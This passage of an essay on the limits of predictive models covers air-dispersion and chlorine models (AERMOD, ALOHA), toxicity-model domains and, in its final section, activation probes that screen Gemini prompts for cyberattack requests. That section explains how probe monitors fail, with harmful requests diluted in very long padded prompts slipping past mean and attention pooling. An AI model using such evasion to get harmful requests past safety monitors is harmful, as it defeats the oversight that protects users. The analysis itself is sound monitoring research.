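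Expiry times and forced updates protect against a forecast that was right when staff made it but has since gone out of date. They don't correct a model that is wrong about the present weather. Correcting that error requires comparing the model with observations from outside it, such as the satellite image in 2001 or the radar that followed the Delta II clouds. An expiry date on an AI gate's test results could similarly protect against results that were right at the time of testing but have since gone out of date.

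The coastal location provided some of the protection. Launch ranges are built beside the sea partly so that accidents happen over water, and in May 1995 the forecast of an offshore wind was correct, which mattered more to the public than the error in height. In August 1994 the pipeline broke without warning, so nobody had chosen the weather. The cloud happened to drift out to sea, while the simulation carried it inland. If the two directions had been reversed, the map would have shown the inland areas as clear while the gas was moving towards them.

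## Models that predicted too much harm: light winds and chlorine spills

Simple models left out a hazard at Buncefield and Satartia, but a model used outside its valid conditions can also predict harm that does not occur. AERMOD, the model behind many US air pollution permits, predicted too much pollution in light winds, and six models of chlorine clouds implied far more deaths than three railcar accidents caused. Light wind was a main cause of AERMOD's error but is only one of several possible causes of the chlorine models' error.

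### AERMOD in light winds

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted AERMOD in 2005 as its preferred model for distances up to 50 km. Like the Gaussian plume formula, AERMOD assumes a steady wind in a straight line, but it calculates turbulence from weather data instead of looking up a stability class. According to EPA's *Revisions to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2017), applications for certain industrial permits must use the agency's preferred models. A prediction above the legal limit can block the permit, so AERMOD serves as a gate.

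Before AERMOD, EPA told modellers to apply a minimum wind speed of 1 m/s. AERMOD accepts lower speeds because its developers added a method for modelling how plumes meander in light wind. Meandering carries gas well off the centreline and lowers the hourly average concentration along it, because the plume is there for only part of the hour.

AERMOD's standard settings underestimated how much a plume wanders in light winds. The program blends a narrow plume with one that spreads equally in all directions, and it gave the narrow plume too much weight. It also underestimated the friction velocity, a measure of the turbulence that wind creates as it drags over the ground. AERMOD uses this velocity to calculate how strongly the wind fluctuates sideways. Close to the source, a plume's sideways spread is roughly this fluctuation multiplied by the travel time. AERMOD's default minimum fluctuation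 of 0.2 m/s gives a spread of 60 m after five minutes. Field measurements suggest a minimum nearer 0.5 m/s, which gives a spread of 150 m and lowers the centreline concentration by a factor of 2.5.

A team of consultants and power-industry researchers tested AERMOD against sulphur dioxide readings near tall chimneys, using four years of data from Mercer County, North Dakota, and three from the area around the Gibson power station in Indiana. For each monitor, they compared the predicted and measured 99th percentiles of the daily highest hourly concentrations, the statistic the US limit uses. At three North Dakota monitors on lower ground, predictions were within 5 to 30% of the readings. At the monitor on the highest ground, AERMOD predicted more than twice the measured value, and most of its highest predictions came from hours with light wind and stable air. Corrections for light wind reduced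 the prediction there to less than 1.3 times the measured value.

In Indiana, where the ground is flat, AERMOD's predictions were 9 to 50% too high, but the same corrections made little difference. The highest concentrations there mostly occurred in the daytime, when the sun's heat mixes the air, so the cause must be something else. One possibility is that when smoke rises above the mixed layer, AERMOD predicts that it will come back down too soon and too concentrated.

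The team got the best results at both sites by running AERMOD on ten-minute winds instead of hourly averages, so the model used measured swings in wind direction. Predictions then ranged from 11% too low to 20% too high in North Dakota, and from 2% too low to 14% too high in Indiana. The power industry benefits from lower predictions, so independent tests of the corrections matter.

### A correction that could weaken protection

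EPA proposed two changes to AERMOD. One, called ADJ_U*, raises the friction velocity in light wind and stable air. Most commenters supported the proposal, but a few feared that it would make the model predict too little pollution. One pointed to a field study at Tracy, where 106 monitors measured a tracer gas released from a tall chimney near high ground. With ADJ_U*, AERMOD's predictions for Tracy were far too low.

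EPA repeated the test and got the same result. But the Tracy researchers had measured turbulence directly, at several heights, which few sites do. EPA ran the model again without the measured profiles of turbulence and temperature, to imitate the data that an ordinary airport provides:

| Weather data | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, including measured turbulence | Good agreement | About 40% too low |
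| Airport-type data | About 4 times too high | Very good agreement |

This is probably because measured turbulence already includes the sideways fluctuations that AERMOD otherwise underestimates, so the correction counts them twice. Predictions were also too low for a 1972 ground-level release experiment at Idaho Falls when EPA combined the correction with measured turbulence.

In the 2017 rule, EPA therefore approved the correction only for use without measured turbulence. This restriction answers the objection for the conditions EPA tested. The agency also had published studies that compared calculated friction velocities with measured ones, which check the cause of the error as well as the final concentrations. The tracer evidence is more limited, because two of the key experiments date from 1974 and had samplers no more than 400 m from the source.

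EPA postponed a decision on the other change, LOWWIND3, which raised the minimum sideways fluctuation from 0.2 to 0.3 m/s and adjusted the treatment of meander. In some field studies it made the predictions too low, and the shortfall grew with distance. EPA said it could not assure the public that the change would not bias predictions downwards. Developers who loosen an AI gate because it raises false alarms in one kind of session similarly risk underestimating harm in other kinds if the change applies to every session.

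### Three chlorine accidents

On 6 January 2005, two trains collided in Graniteville, South Carolina, and a ruptured railcar released about 60 tons of chlorine, most of it in the first minute. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Chlorine Transport and Fate* (Buckley, Hunter and colleagues, 2011) reports that nine people died and 72 were hospitalized. *Modeling Dispersion from Chemicals Released After a Train Collision in Graniteville* reports more than 500 injuries in total.

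In *Comparison of six widely‐used dense gas dispersion models*, Hanna, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2008) applied the six models to Graniteville and two other chlorine releases. At Macdona, Texas, an accident had also torn a large hole in a railcar, and at Festus, Missouri, a one-inch line had burst during unloading. Given the same release rate, the models mostly agreed with each other within a factor of two. For Graniteville, they predicted concentrations above 2,000 parts per million (ppm) out to about 1.3 km and above 20 ppm out to about 14 km.

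Hanna and Chang pointed out in *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical (TIC) Model Systems* that, by the usual health standards, this meant everyone within 1 km would die and people up to 10 km away would suffer some effect. In fact all the deaths at the three sites occurred within about 100 m of the source. A later paper by Hanna and others puts the casualties within a few hundred metres.

If the predicted trend continues inwards, the concentration 300 m from the Graniteville railcar would be about 15 times the value at 1.3 km, and at 100 m it would be more than 100 times that value. If breathing 2,000 ppm always killed, the predictions would have to be too high by roughly those factors to explain where the deaths stopped. But nobody measured chlorine in the air during the main releases, so the comparison is between predicted and actual harm. An error at any step from the hole in the tank to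 the victims' lungs could have caused the mismatch. As in ETEX, the models could also share an error, because none of the six calculations included any loss of chlorine from the cloud.

### Possible causes of the mismatch

The calculated concentration is roughly proportional to the release rate, which investigators had to reconstruct afterwards. They were unsure of the temperature of the chlorine in the railcars, but they had a fairly good estimate of how much escaped at Graniteville, so the total cannot have been wrong by a factor of 15. The rate at which chlorine entered the air is less certain, because it escapes as a mixture of gas and fine droplets, and some of the liquid may hit the ground and evaporate more slowly. The inputs for one later trial assigned about a third of the chlorine to this slower evaporation, which would reduce the initial rate only modestly.

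Loss to surfaces could have a much larger effect. Chlorine reacts with soil, plants and water, so a cloud near the ground loses gas as it travels. Hanna and Chang estimated how far a plume travels before losing half its gas, assuming a wind of 1 m/s and a deposition velocity (the rate of loss to a surface divided by the concentration just above it) of 1 cm/s. The distance is more than 10 km in stability classes A and B, 400 m in class D and only 100 m in class F, where the gas stays close to the ground. The surviving fraction shrinks exponentially as the deposition velocity rises, so at 3 cm/s, a value sometimes suggested for chlorine, only an eighth would remain after 100 m in class F.

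These figures may be too high near a large spill, where surfaces can become saturated. Buckley and colleagues cite experiments in which plants took up very little chlorine once the air contained more than 1 ppm, because the gas damaged their leaf pores. They also simulated Graniteville with SCIPUFF, one of the six models, using detailed local winds and deposition velocities of 0, 1 and 3 cm/s. The 1 cm/s run best matched the records of human exposure and bleached vegetation. They chose that value after seeing the records, so the match shows that deposition could explain the pattern but does not rule out other causes.

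Shelter must also have helped some people, since the trains collided at 2:40 a.m., when most residents were presumably indoors. If a cloud took ten minutes to pass a house that exchanges half its air every hour (an illustrative rate), the indoor concentration would reach only about 8% of the outdoor level. Real exchange rates vary widely, and nobody could reconstruct them for every house.

For an hour's exposure to chlorine, the US guideline sets its most severe level at 20 ppm, above which members of the public, including vulnerable people, could suffer life-threatening effects. That is a sensible level for a warning, but counting everyone who breathes 20 ppm as a casualty greatly exaggerates the toll, because not all of them will die. The guideline's thresholds are based on a few human cases and some animal studies, and experts disagree about how large a safety margin they include.

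Weather may have contributed too. The dense-gas models calculate how fast air mixes into the top of the cloud with a formula of this form:

w = A u* / (1 + B Ri)

Here w is the speed at which air enters the cloud, u* is the friction velocity, and A and B are constants fitted to experiments. Ri is the Richardson number, which is large when the cloud is heavy and the wind is weak. In near-calm air, w approaches zero, and Hanna and Chang report that the formula tends to break down. A US government panel suggested that in these conditions the chlorine sits around the railcar in a dense pool of mist and leaks slowly into the air passing above. People downwind would breathe a lower concentration for longer, and a given total dose of chlorine does less harm when the exposure is spread out.

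Still air let a slow leak at Buncefield build an enormous flammable cloud, but in a sudden chlorine release it may keep the gas near the wreck. Hanna and Chang also questioned the usual assumption that light wind and stable air are the worst case for such releases. In calculations for an imaginary railcar release in Chicago, the highest concentration at each distance hardly changed with wind speed, even down to 0.25 m/s.

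The simulations of Graniteville found that local hills had little effect on the wind, but the heavy chlorine still settled into a shallow valley beside the railway.

### Testing the idea of a trapped cloud

The 2010 Jack Rabbit trials tested whether a dense cloud can linger in light wind. At Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in the Utah desert, researchers dug a depression 50 m wide and 2 m deep and released one or two tons of chlorine at its center. Hanna, Britter and colleagues describe five chlorine releases in *Comparing Results of Two Chlorine Release Field Experiments*. In four, the wind was between 0.6 and 1.4 m/s, and the cloud stayed in the depression for several minutes after the release ended. In the fifth, the wind was 6.2 m/s and the cloud left the depression at once.

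Gary Briggs's formula assumes that the rate at which wind removes gas from a hollow is proportional to the cube of the wind speed. In a worked example for one ton of chlorine in a shallow basin, it predicts that a 1 m/s wind takes 40 minutes to clear the gas and a 5 m/s wind takes about 25 seconds.

An earlier set of releases on open, flat desert at the same site showed no significant delay, even in a wind of 1.8 m/s. Those releases also differed in that the chlorine usually shot out sideways or upwards and mixed with much more air. The 2010 trials show that a cloud can be trapped when the ground and wind both favour it. Since the researchers built the depression to trap gas, the trials do not show how much chlorine stayed near the railcars in the three accidents.

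### Seventeen models against measured chlorine

*Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments* (Fox, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger series, which the US Department of Homeland Security led at Dugway in 2015 and 2016. The team made nine chlorine releases of about 5 to 20 tons each on a flat salt plain, five of them among shipping containers arranged like city buildings. Sensors stood in arcs from 200 m to 11 km downwind.

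Modellers then ran 17 models on three of the trials, using release rates and weather data supplied by the organisers. In *Jack Rabbit II Inter-model Comparison Exercise*, Chang, Hanna and Mazzola (2019) asked, "Are models wrong, or do we run models wrong?" At any one distance, the highest prediction was 10 to 30 times the lowest, and the measured peak always fell between them. Nine of the models predicted too much on average, and eight predicted too little.

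Five of the six models used for the railcar accidents took part. SCIPUFF ran as part of a larger program, HPAC, and two teams ran SLAB. The first column of results below shows the geometric mean of the ratio of predicted to measured concentration, over the five nearest distances in each trial.

| Model | Predicted ÷ measured | Predictions within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | 1.1 | 60% |
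| SCIPUFF (in HPAC) | 1.1 | 73% |
| PHAST | 0.7 | 40% |
| SLAB, French team | 0.9 | 60% |
| SLAB, US team | 1.5 | 67% |
| TRACE | 2.2 | 27% |

These average errors are all far smaller than the factor of 15 or more needed to explain the accidents. The two SLAB results also show that a user's choices can noticeably change a model's bias.

Some of the apparent overprediction came from the instruments. Six of the 18 measured peaks were at the upper limit of their sensors, so the true concentrations were probably higher. Tucker, Gant and colleagues (2021) found in *DRIFT dispersion model predictions for the Jack Rabbit II model inter-comparison exercise* that HSE's program DRIFT overpredicted concentrations on average when they used all the measurements. When they left out the saturated sensors and the arcs with too few sensors, DRIFT met the usual standards for a dense-gas model.

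Hanna, Mazzola and colleagues (2021), in *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical Model Systems*, concluded that the models of release and spread were now less likely to be the cause of the overpredicted casualties. They suggested that the treatment of deposition or health effects might still need improvement. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the trials did not reproduce the accidents. The largest release in the three compared trials was under 9 tonnes, far less than at Graniteville. The modellers also knew the release rate, and some had seen the data while helping to plan the experiments.

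The trials still extended the range of conditions in which these models are valid, because modellers now have measurements from multi-ton chlorine releases over flat, dry ground. That range does not include near-calm air, hills or vegetation. Winds near the source in the three compared trials were 1.5, 2.4 and 4.0 m/s, and none of the nine main releases took place in wind below 1.5 m/s. The salt plain also absorbed little chlorine, so deposition needs separate trials.

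### What "conservative" leaves out

Whether a model overpredicts depends heavily on conditions. At Tracy, changing the weather data and correction turned AERMOD's large overprediction into an underprediction. This matters because engineers often call a model "conservative" if it tends to overpredict, and trust it as a gate for that reason.

A model can also overstate one kind of harm while understating another. The chlorine models probably overstated how far from the railcars people would die. But if a heavy cloud lingers in a hollow, a model that assumes it moves quickly downwind will understate how long rescuers near the wreck are in danger. Hanna and colleagues estimated that a hollow could turn a 30-second release into one lasting about an hour.

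Overstating the distance can also cause harm. Utah Valley University (2017), whose emergency response specialists reviewed the Jack Rabbit results, advises people to shelter indoors if they cannot evacuate. An exaggerated danger zone could lead officials to evacuate people who would have been safer staying indoors.

Adding deposition would make the chlorine models more realistic, but the right amount depends on the place. Setting the deposition velocity to match Graniteville would probably improve predictions for similar countryside. On a dry salt plain like Dugway, the same setting would make the model subtract chlorine that was still in the air.

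## A model that states and enforces its own limits

NOAA and EPA developed ALOHA, the program whose predictions came close to the measured chlorine at Dugway, for US emergency responders dealing with spills on the scale of a transport accident. A responder enters the chemical, the weather and details of the leak, and ALOHA draws a threat zone, the area where the concentration may exceed a chosen level. The software enforces some of its limits by not calculating or drawing a result. It displays others on the map beside the threat zone, and the rest appear only in written warnings.

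| Condition | Kind of limit | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Wind below about 1 m/s at a height of 10 m | Enforced | Rejects the wind speed |
| More than 10 km from the leak | Enforced | Cuts the zone off at 10 km |
| More than an hour after the release begins | Enforced | Makes no prediction |
| Hazard distance under 50 m | Enforced | Draws no zone |
| Uncertain wind direction | Displayed | Draws dashed lines on both sides of the zone |
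| Very stable air | Written | Draws a zone as usual |
| Hills, valleys and large buildings | Written | Treats the ground as flat and open |
| Mixtures of chemicals | Written | Models a single chemical if the user picks one |

### What the software refuses to do

According to NOAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about ALOHA*, the 10 km limit comes mainly from the field trials behind ALOHA's equations. Nearly all the measurements in those trials were within 1 km of the source, so the enforced limit is about ten times the distance that most of the evidence covers.

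The one-hour limit exists because the wind changes, according to NOAA and EPA's *ALOHA User's Manual* (2007). The program's technical documentation, *ALOHA (Areal Locations of Hazardous Atmospheres) 5.4.4* (Jones, Lehr and colleagues, 2013), defines the threat zone by the highest concentration at each point over all time. If the software follows that definition, the limit is looser than it sounds, because a long zone in a light wind includes places that the gas would reach well after one hour. For example, gas in a wind of 1 m/s takes 2.8 hours to travel 10 km.

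ALOHA does not draw toxic zones shorter than 50 m because gas is patchy close to a leak, so a concentration averaged over several minutes is a poor guide to what someone there would breathe. The area may still be dangerous when no zone is drawn, since concentrations are highest next to the leak.

ALOHA rejects wind speeds below its minimum, but it cannot check whether the speed a user enters matches the actual wind. Jones and colleagues wrote that ALOHA should not be used in very low winds or calm, yet a responder in a dead calm can enter 1 m/s and get an ordinary-looking zone. The Jaipur inquiry did much the same with PHAST.

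ALOHA handles heavy gases better. Unless the user chooses a model, the program calculates a Richardson number from the inputs:

Ri = g′H / u*²

Here g′ reflects the extra weight of the gas, u* is the friction velocity, and H is a height that represents the size of the source. If Ri is below 1, turbulence matters more than the weight of the gas, and ALOHA uses a Gaussian formula. Otherwise it uses a dense-gas model. ALOHA therefore has a regime check, which tests whether a case is within a model's valid conditions, and a more suitable model to fall back on. The check works because the user has already entered all the data it requires.

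### Lines for an uncertain wind

The dashed lines beside a threat zone show how far the zone could swing if the wind changed direction. According to NOAA and EPA's manual, there is a 95% chance that the hazard will stay between them. At the lowest wind speeds the program accepts, the lines become a circle because the wind could blow from any direction. The lines are more useful than a general warning because they appear on the map and change with the weather.

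The lines may still be too narrow in winds just above the minimum. Jones and colleagues give the angle on each side as

α = arctan(2σy / 300u)

where u is the wind speed at 3 m and σy is the plume's sideways spread at the distance the wind covers in five minutes (300 seconds). With the coefficients they list, the angle is about 8.5 degrees in class D with a wind of 5 m/s, but only about 4.5 degrees in class F. By this formula, the lines are narrower on a clear, quiet night than on an overcast, breezy one.

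Real plumes show the opposite pattern. Hanna and colleagues reported that wind direction on nearly calm nights has a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If the swings follow a bell curve, the wind stays within 4.5 degrees of its average direction only about 18% of the time. The second house in the earlier example is 11 degrees off the plume's centreline. In class F with a wind of 1.2 m/s, the outer edge of the lines at that distance would be about 9 degrees off the centreline, so the house would appear to be outside the danger area. The formula bases its angle on the plume's spread over a few minutes, which leaves out slower changes in wind direction.

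### Warnings that depend on the reader

Written limits are the weakest of the three because they work only if someone remembers them at the right moment. ALOHA shows a list of its limitations every time it starts, and the user clicks OK to continue. The list is the same for every accident, so it is easy to accept without reading, like Claude Code's approval requests. Users can export a threat zone to Google Earth, and a commander who receives only that map will not have seen the list.

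The warning about very stable air covers a common situation. In NOAA's *ALOHA's Limitations*, "very stable" means classes E and F. ALOHA's lookup table assigns one of those classes to every night with a wind below 3 m/s, unless the sky is completely overcast. This fills the cells that Turner left blank. In their manual, NOAA and EPA tell responders that models like ALOHA are "not very reliable" in very stable air. They cite the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, as an example of what can happen in such air.

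NOAA nevertheless advises responders to try class E or F with a low wind speed when a release may continue into the night. ALOHA normally blocks stability classes that do not fit the weather the user has entered, so NOAA suggests clicking the Override button if necessary. This is a reasonable way to find out how much worse the hazard could become, but it does not guarantee an upper bound. NOAA warns that in winds below 3 mph (1.3 m/s) the real concentration may stay higher than ALOHA predicts, especially near the source.

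If the program did not run in stability class F, responders would have no forecast on the nights when gas travels furthest. But it calculates the stability class before it draws the zone, so NOAA could have it print the written limit on the map as a warning without asking users for more information.

Terrain is harder, because ALOHA has no input for it. The program stores the altitude of each city in its library, and the user classifies the ground as open country, forest or town, or water, but neither input describes a slope. ALOHA would therefore predict the same zone for a leak on a plain as for the same leak on a hillside above a town like Satartia. Jones and colleagues say ALOHA is designed to give "a close upper bound" on hazard distances, but overestimating the distance downwind does not protect people who are downhill in another direction.

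ALOHA enforces its limit on mixtures only in part and relies on written warnings for the rest. Its library contains mostly pure chemicals, so a user cannot select most mixtures, but can still select one ingredient or a similar chemical. For example, the library leaves out sulfuric acid because it evaporates too slowly to form a dangerous cloud over a large area, but includes oleum, a mixture of sulfuric acid and sulfur trioxide. NOAA warns users not to substitute oleum for sulfuric acid, because ALOHA would model only the sulfur trioxide. Users also have to account for chemical reactions themselves. Aluminium phosphide gives off phosphine when it gets wet, so the user has to know to model phosphine instead.

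By contrast, the written limits of HYSPLIT, the NOAA model tested on the first ETEX release, include an alternative model. NOAA's *HYSPLIT model limitations, product interpretation, and information* rules out using HYSPLIT for dense gases and recommends ALOHA for distances under 1 km.

### The current version

ALOHA's limits appear not to have changed. The version on EPA's *ALOHA Software* page, 5.4.7, dates from September 2016, and NOAA's *ALOHA Development History* lists no change to the limits on wind speed, distance or time. A 2011 update widened the range of values that some unspecified fields accept, but Jones and colleagues still gave 1 m/s as the minimum wind speed in 2013. In 2025 EPA and NOAA announced new versions of two companion programs, but not of ALOHA.

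Since 2015, ALOHA has included a method relevant to the railcar accidents. It predicts when chlorine or ammonia from a damaged railcar will form a stationary pool of mist, and calculates how fast the gas leaves the pool. The US Navy developed the method from field tests. Users can still choose the older calculation, and the minimum wind speed applies to both.

### Conditions attached to an approval

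A developer's list of limits is more credible if someone else has checked it. In the late 1990s a European project, SMEDIS, set out to do this for 28 dense-gas models, including PHAST, DRIFT, SLAB and DEGADIS, the model that ALOHA adapts for heavy gases. Its protocol has three parts:

- Scientific assessment examines the model's assumptions and how people use it.
- Verification checks that the computer program correctly carries out the mathematics.
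- Validation compares the predictions with experiments.

ALOHA's developers verified its dense-gas calculations by comparing them with those of the original DEGADIS in 24 scenarios, and the results had a correlation of 0.997. This is strong evidence that they copied the model faithfully, but no evidence that either program predicts real clouds accurately. Validation can provide that evidence, but only for conditions that have been tested experimentally, so scientific assessment has to identify the processes that a model leaves out.

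Earlier evaluations of dense-gas models had mostly used flat, open ground. SMEDIS concentrated on terrain, obstacles and clouds that contain liquid droplets, because industrial sites have all of these. Each of the 28 models received its own evaluation report, but the organisers removed the models' names to protect commercial interests, so site managers could not tell which of the reported weaknesses applied to the model they used.

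The US protocol for liquefied natural gas grew out of this work. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, one of the SMEDIS partners, wrote it in 2007 with the same three parts, and PHMSA adopted it to judge models that its siting rule does not name. In 2011 PHMSA used it to approve particular versions of PHAST and of FLACS, a CFD program. The siting rule, not the protocol, specifies the weather conditions to model, so a developer could use an approved model and follow the rule without ever calculating what happens in still air.

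EPA allows AERMOD's light-wind correction only when the model is run without measured turbulence. A permit reviewer can enforce this limit by looking at the input files. An instruction to avoid "complex terrain" would be much harder to enforce, because the reviewer would first have to decide how steep a hill must be to count as complex.

Approvals can also apply to a single version. The Department of Energy keeps a register of software for safety analysis at its sites, and the *ALOHA* listing covers version 5.4.4, which the department evaluated in 2014. EPA now distributes 5.4.7. Tying approval to a version ensures that the evaluation describes the software in use, but it can preserve old mistakes. Version 5.4.4 predates the developers' 2016 correction of an equation that could affect some calculations of burning gas jets.

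### A defined domain of applicability

Chemists who predict toxicity treat a statement of limits as part of a valid model. Their models estimate how poisonous a chemical is from its structure and properties, which can make testing it on animals unnecessary. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. A model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability", suitable measures of its accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

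Developers usually start defining the domain from the chemicals they used to build the model. The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each property and accepts a new chemical if it falls within every range. This can let through unfamiliar combinations. Suppose the light molecules in the original set all dissolve easily in water and the heavy ones all dissolve easily in fat. A heavy molecule that dissolves easily in water would pass both range checks, even though the original set contains nothing like it. Some developers therefore measure how much a new chemical differs from the most similar ones in the original set.

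A model can be wrong even about a case with a familiar combination of properties if the mechanism is different. For many industrial chemicals, toxicity to fish rises steadily with the tendency to dissolve in fat, and a simple equation predicts toxicity well. Acrolein dissolves poorly in fat, so the equation predicts low toxicity, but acrolein reacts with proteins and is far more toxic than predicted. The equation has no input for reactivity, just as ALOHA has none for slopes. Chemists therefore check each chemical's structure separately for groups of atoms known to react, and don't apply the equation to any chemical that contains one.

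The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies a model's limits to each prediction. A company may use a model's result in place of a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain, among other conditions. The company therefore has to show that the model suits that particular chemical, whereas a general approval would leave that judgement to the user. The drawback of the stricter rule is that a narrow domain leaves more chemicals to test.

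ALOHA could have a similar check for terrain. Elevation maps are widely available, so it could compare the height of the leak with the surrounding ground before drawing a zone for a heavy gas. If the ground sloped down towards a town, the program could warn the user or withhold the zone, even though its dispersion model would still treat the ground as flat. NOAA would have to decide how steep a slope should trigger the warning, based on releases on real hillsides, where researchers have run far fewer trials than on flat ground.

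## Activation probes on inputs longer than their training data

An activation probe that works on short prompts can miss almost every dangerous request in very long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to catch people who ask Gemini, the company's language model, for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they report that the simplest probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in prompts of roughly 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A program can count the tokens in a prompt exactly, so a limit on length should be easier to enforce than ALOHA's limit on hills.

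### From activations to a verdict

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A linear probe reads the list from one layer, often near the middle. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for that token. The next step, pooling, combines the token scores into one score for the whole prompt. If that score is above a threshold, the probe flags the prompt. The simplest kind of pooling takes the mean, so the score of a prompt with n tokens is

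S = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the tokens and w is the list of weights.

Developers find the weights by training the probe on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The probe may rely on any feature that happens to separate the two groups. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early probes for true statements failed on simple negations, which suggested they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

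Probes are attractive as a first gate because they need very little extra computation, only a few sums on activations the model already computes to answer the prompt. Checking every prompt with a second language model of similar size could double the cost of the service. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

### Short and long prompts to Gemini

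The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all single short prompts. The researchers left out long prompts because the activations of a million tokens take so much memory. To build long test prompts, they surrounded a harmful or harmless request with public code until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They put harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They trained 100 probes of each design from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which also had no long prompts.

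These are the error rates for six of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions to spot attacks:

| Classifier | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
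| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The two probes that missed most of the long attacks also raised the fewest false alarms on long prompts. Users complain about false alarms, but a missed attack may never be discovered. A developer who tracked only complaints could have concluded that these probes worked better on long prompts than on short ones.

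The paper's overall score also obscures how many long attacks a probe misses. Kramár and colleagues combine all the error rates into one test error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The published figures fit this formula if each weight applies to the average of all the rates of that kind. Long attacks are one of five kinds of attack, so their miss rate has a weight of only 1/57 in the total. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but this added only 1.5 percentage points to its test error. Its total was 3.5%, not far above the 2.6% of the rolling-means probe, which missed only 3% of long attacks. The heavy weight on false alarms makes sense for setting a threshold, because nearly all real prompts are harmless, but it makes the combined score a poor guide to what a probe misses.

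The number of long attacks used in the test is unclear. One table lists 1,718 in the test set, but according to an appendix, the researchers excluded most of their long attacks because they overlapped with the training data, which left 436. Nearly all the published miss rates for long attacks are exact multiples of 1/231, so the test probably used 231. In that case, the rolling-means probe missed seven, and its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 6%. The mean probe clearly failed, since it would have caught only two of the 231.

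### Why the mean hides an attack

Suppose a probe averages token scores, which run from 0 to 1, and flags any prompt whose mean is above 0.15. A harmful request contains 20 tokens that score 0.9, and every other token in the prompt scores 0.05 (all figures are invented). With 80 other tokens, the mean is 0.22 and the probe flags the prompt. With 9,980 other tokens, the mean is about 0.052 and the probe does not flag it. The mean falls below the threshold once the prompt is longer than 170 tokens.

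Lowering the threshold would not help, because a harmless prompt in this example has a mean of 0.05, and real ones differ from one another by far more than 0.002.

An attention probe also fails, but only on longer prompts. It takes a weighted average, using a second set of learned weights to determine how much each token counts. If each harmful token in the example counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the score is 0.87 in the 100-token prompt and 0.19 in the 10,000-token prompt, still above the threshold. But in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones by about 450 to 1, and the score falls to 0.052.

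The real probes must also begin to fail somewhere between the two lengths that the researchers tested. The short attacks were under 10,000 tokens and the long prompts were close to the maximum, so the results do not show where each probe's limit is. A developer who wanted to set a length limit for a probe would need to test lengths in between.

### Pooling that keeps a short attack visible

Taking the highest token score prevents dilution, because the harmful request scores 0.9 however long the prompt is. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens triggers the probe 0.1% of the time. At 10,000 tokens the rate is 9.5%, and at 900,000 it is over 99.9%.

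Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so false alarms should increase more slowly with length than they would if tokens were independent. They still increased a great deal for some of the Gemini probes. A MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each. The version with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Other MultiMax versions flagged between 2% and 44%, depending on their training.

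The researchers chose a compromise for their further experiments, a rolling-means probe that takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the invented example, with equal weights, ten harmful tokens in a row average 0.9 however long the input is. One stray token at 0.9 among nine at 0.05 gives an average of 0.135, below the threshold. An older method, the highest moving average, smooths much less because the newest token makes up half of each average, so the same stray token would score about 0.48. This weaker smoothing probably explains why the older method raised false alarms on 13.5% of long harmless prompts and on about three-quarters of harmless conversations about security.

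The other solution is to train on long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained this way had error rates similar to those of the rolling-means probe, but training cost 22 times as much. The rolling-means probe needed no long training data, but the researchers chose it after comparing test results on long prompts, so its reported 3% miss rate may be slightly too low.

On a set of public datasets with no shift between training and testing, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other, so tests on short text alone would not have shown a need for better pooling. Better pooling also left other weaknesses. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of attacks that emerged gradually over several turns of conversation, a kind of attack with only 41 examples in the training set.

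### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also paired the probe with a language model. The pair allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the pair had a lower test error than either classifier alone. It is less certain how much this reduces use of the language model, because they report sending on 8% of prompts in one place and about 3% in another. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because most of the error bars overlap. They write that one probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results table Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower test error than any probe.

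This arrangement helps only with prompts that the probe scores as doubtful. In the invented example, the long attack scores 0.052 and harmless code scores 0.05. Both would fall below any sensible lower threshold, so the attack would never reach the language model. Adding this second stage to a mean probe would barely reduce the length problem unless a separate rule sent every long prompt to the language model.

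The second stage can also miss more attacks when prompts are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper language model, missed 11% of attacks in short prompts and 55% in long ones. A rule that sent long prompts to this model would still let through more than half of the attacks in them.

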